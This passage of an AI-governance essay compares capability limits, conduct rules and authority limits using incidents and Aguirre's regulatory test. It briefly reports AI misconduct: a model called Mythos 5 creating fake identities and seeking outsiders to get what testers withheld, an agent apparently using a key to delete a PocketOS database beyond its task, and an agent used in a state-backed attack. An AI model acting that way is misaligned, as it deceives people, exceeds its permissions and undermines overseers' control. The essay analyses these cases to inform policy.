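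An officer could count as "involved" by choosing every target, approving a list drawn up by software, or switching the system on in the morning. If the software proposes 100 targets an hour, an officer who reviews them all has 36 seconds for each, and would still count as involved. Neither country can check what the other does, because software that waits for approval looks the same from outside as software that doesn't, and someone could change one into the other in a minute.

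The understanding has a narrower precedent, which the White House put in writing. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even an unwritten understanding gives officers and officials on each side something to cite when somebody proposes removing them from a decision. The first government to remove them openly might also face diplomatic consequences. These benefits would be much larger if the two governments wrote down which decisions they meant.

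### Aguirre's combined test

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes stricter rules for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the strictest rules for systems that are strong in all three. He defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, whether or not anyone has given permission.

Of the four systems at the beginning, the thermostat is weak in all three properties and would need no special rules under this test. The chess program has only intelligence, and only at chess. A model that answers questions has generality and intelligence, as would Scientist AI if it worked as planned. An agent that spends a company's money has all three properties, so its developer would have to meet the strictest safety standards and bear the heaviest legal liability. Aguirre would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations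 until countries agreed to lift the ban. That limit is at least ten times the number of operations needed to train most of this year's Claude models.

The test is attractive because it leaves useful tools alone. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins could become arbitrarily accurate without entering the strictest category. The test also fits Bengio and colleagues' argument that loss of control requires a combination of properties, though their three properties are slightly different.

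The test's weakness is that autonomy is easy to add. A developer could sell a general and intelligent model that only answers questions, and its customers could turn it into an agent with a short program. If regulators ignored this, the strictest rules would be easy to avoid. If they counted every model that could easily be made into an agent, almost every leading model would fall into the strictest category, and a company would gain little by leaving autonomy out. Aguirre might accept that result, since he wants to prevent systems in that category, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who wants the test to steer companies towards safer designs.

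The test also doesn't measure what a system controls. MCAS was weak in all three properties, so it would be in the lowest category.

### Which harms would the rules have prevented?

The cases described so far allow a rough comparison. Each answer assumes that somebody had set the limit sensibly and enforced it.

| Case | Limit on capability | Rule about conduct | Limit on authority |
|---|---|---|---|
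| Knight Capital | No | No | Yes, with a working cut-off at $2 million |
| MCAS | No | No | Yes, with one push per activation |
| Robodebt | No | No | Yes, but it had to bind the department |
| Mythos 5's fake identities | Perhaps | Yes, if the model kept to it | Only by blocking contact with outsiders |
| PocketOS database | Perhaps, since a weaker model might not have used the key | Yes, if the model kept to its task | Yes, with a key that couldn't delete anything |
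| Opus 5's mix-up of two databases | No, and more capability might have helped | No | Yes, with a login for the test copy only |
| Binance theft | Probably not | Probably not | Partly, by slowing withdrawals |
| State-backed attack on about 30 organisations | Yes, if the limit was very low | Partly, if the model refused | No, because the attackers chose the agent's permissions |

Limits on authority work best, partly because most of these cases are accidents inside an organisation that could have set the limits itself. They fail against the state-backed hackers, who did not want to restrain their own agent, and would fail in the same way against anyone who learned how to break old encryption keys.

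A limit on capability could have stopped the hackers only if it had ruled out the models of 2025, which could already do most of the hacking. Altman and Brockman propose limits on systems much more capable than people, far above that level. To deal with misuse of today's models, a company has to rely on the model's refusals, on monitoring its customers and on closing attackers' accounts.

Defenders of capability limits can reasonably object that the table contains only harms that have already happened, all involving systems that people could still switch off. Altman and Brockman are worried about a system that could get round any permission and understand any test, and after harm from such a system, nobody would have the chance to adjust the rules. Mythos 5 provides mild evidence that permissions may not hold for ever, because it looked for a person who could give it what its testers hadn't.
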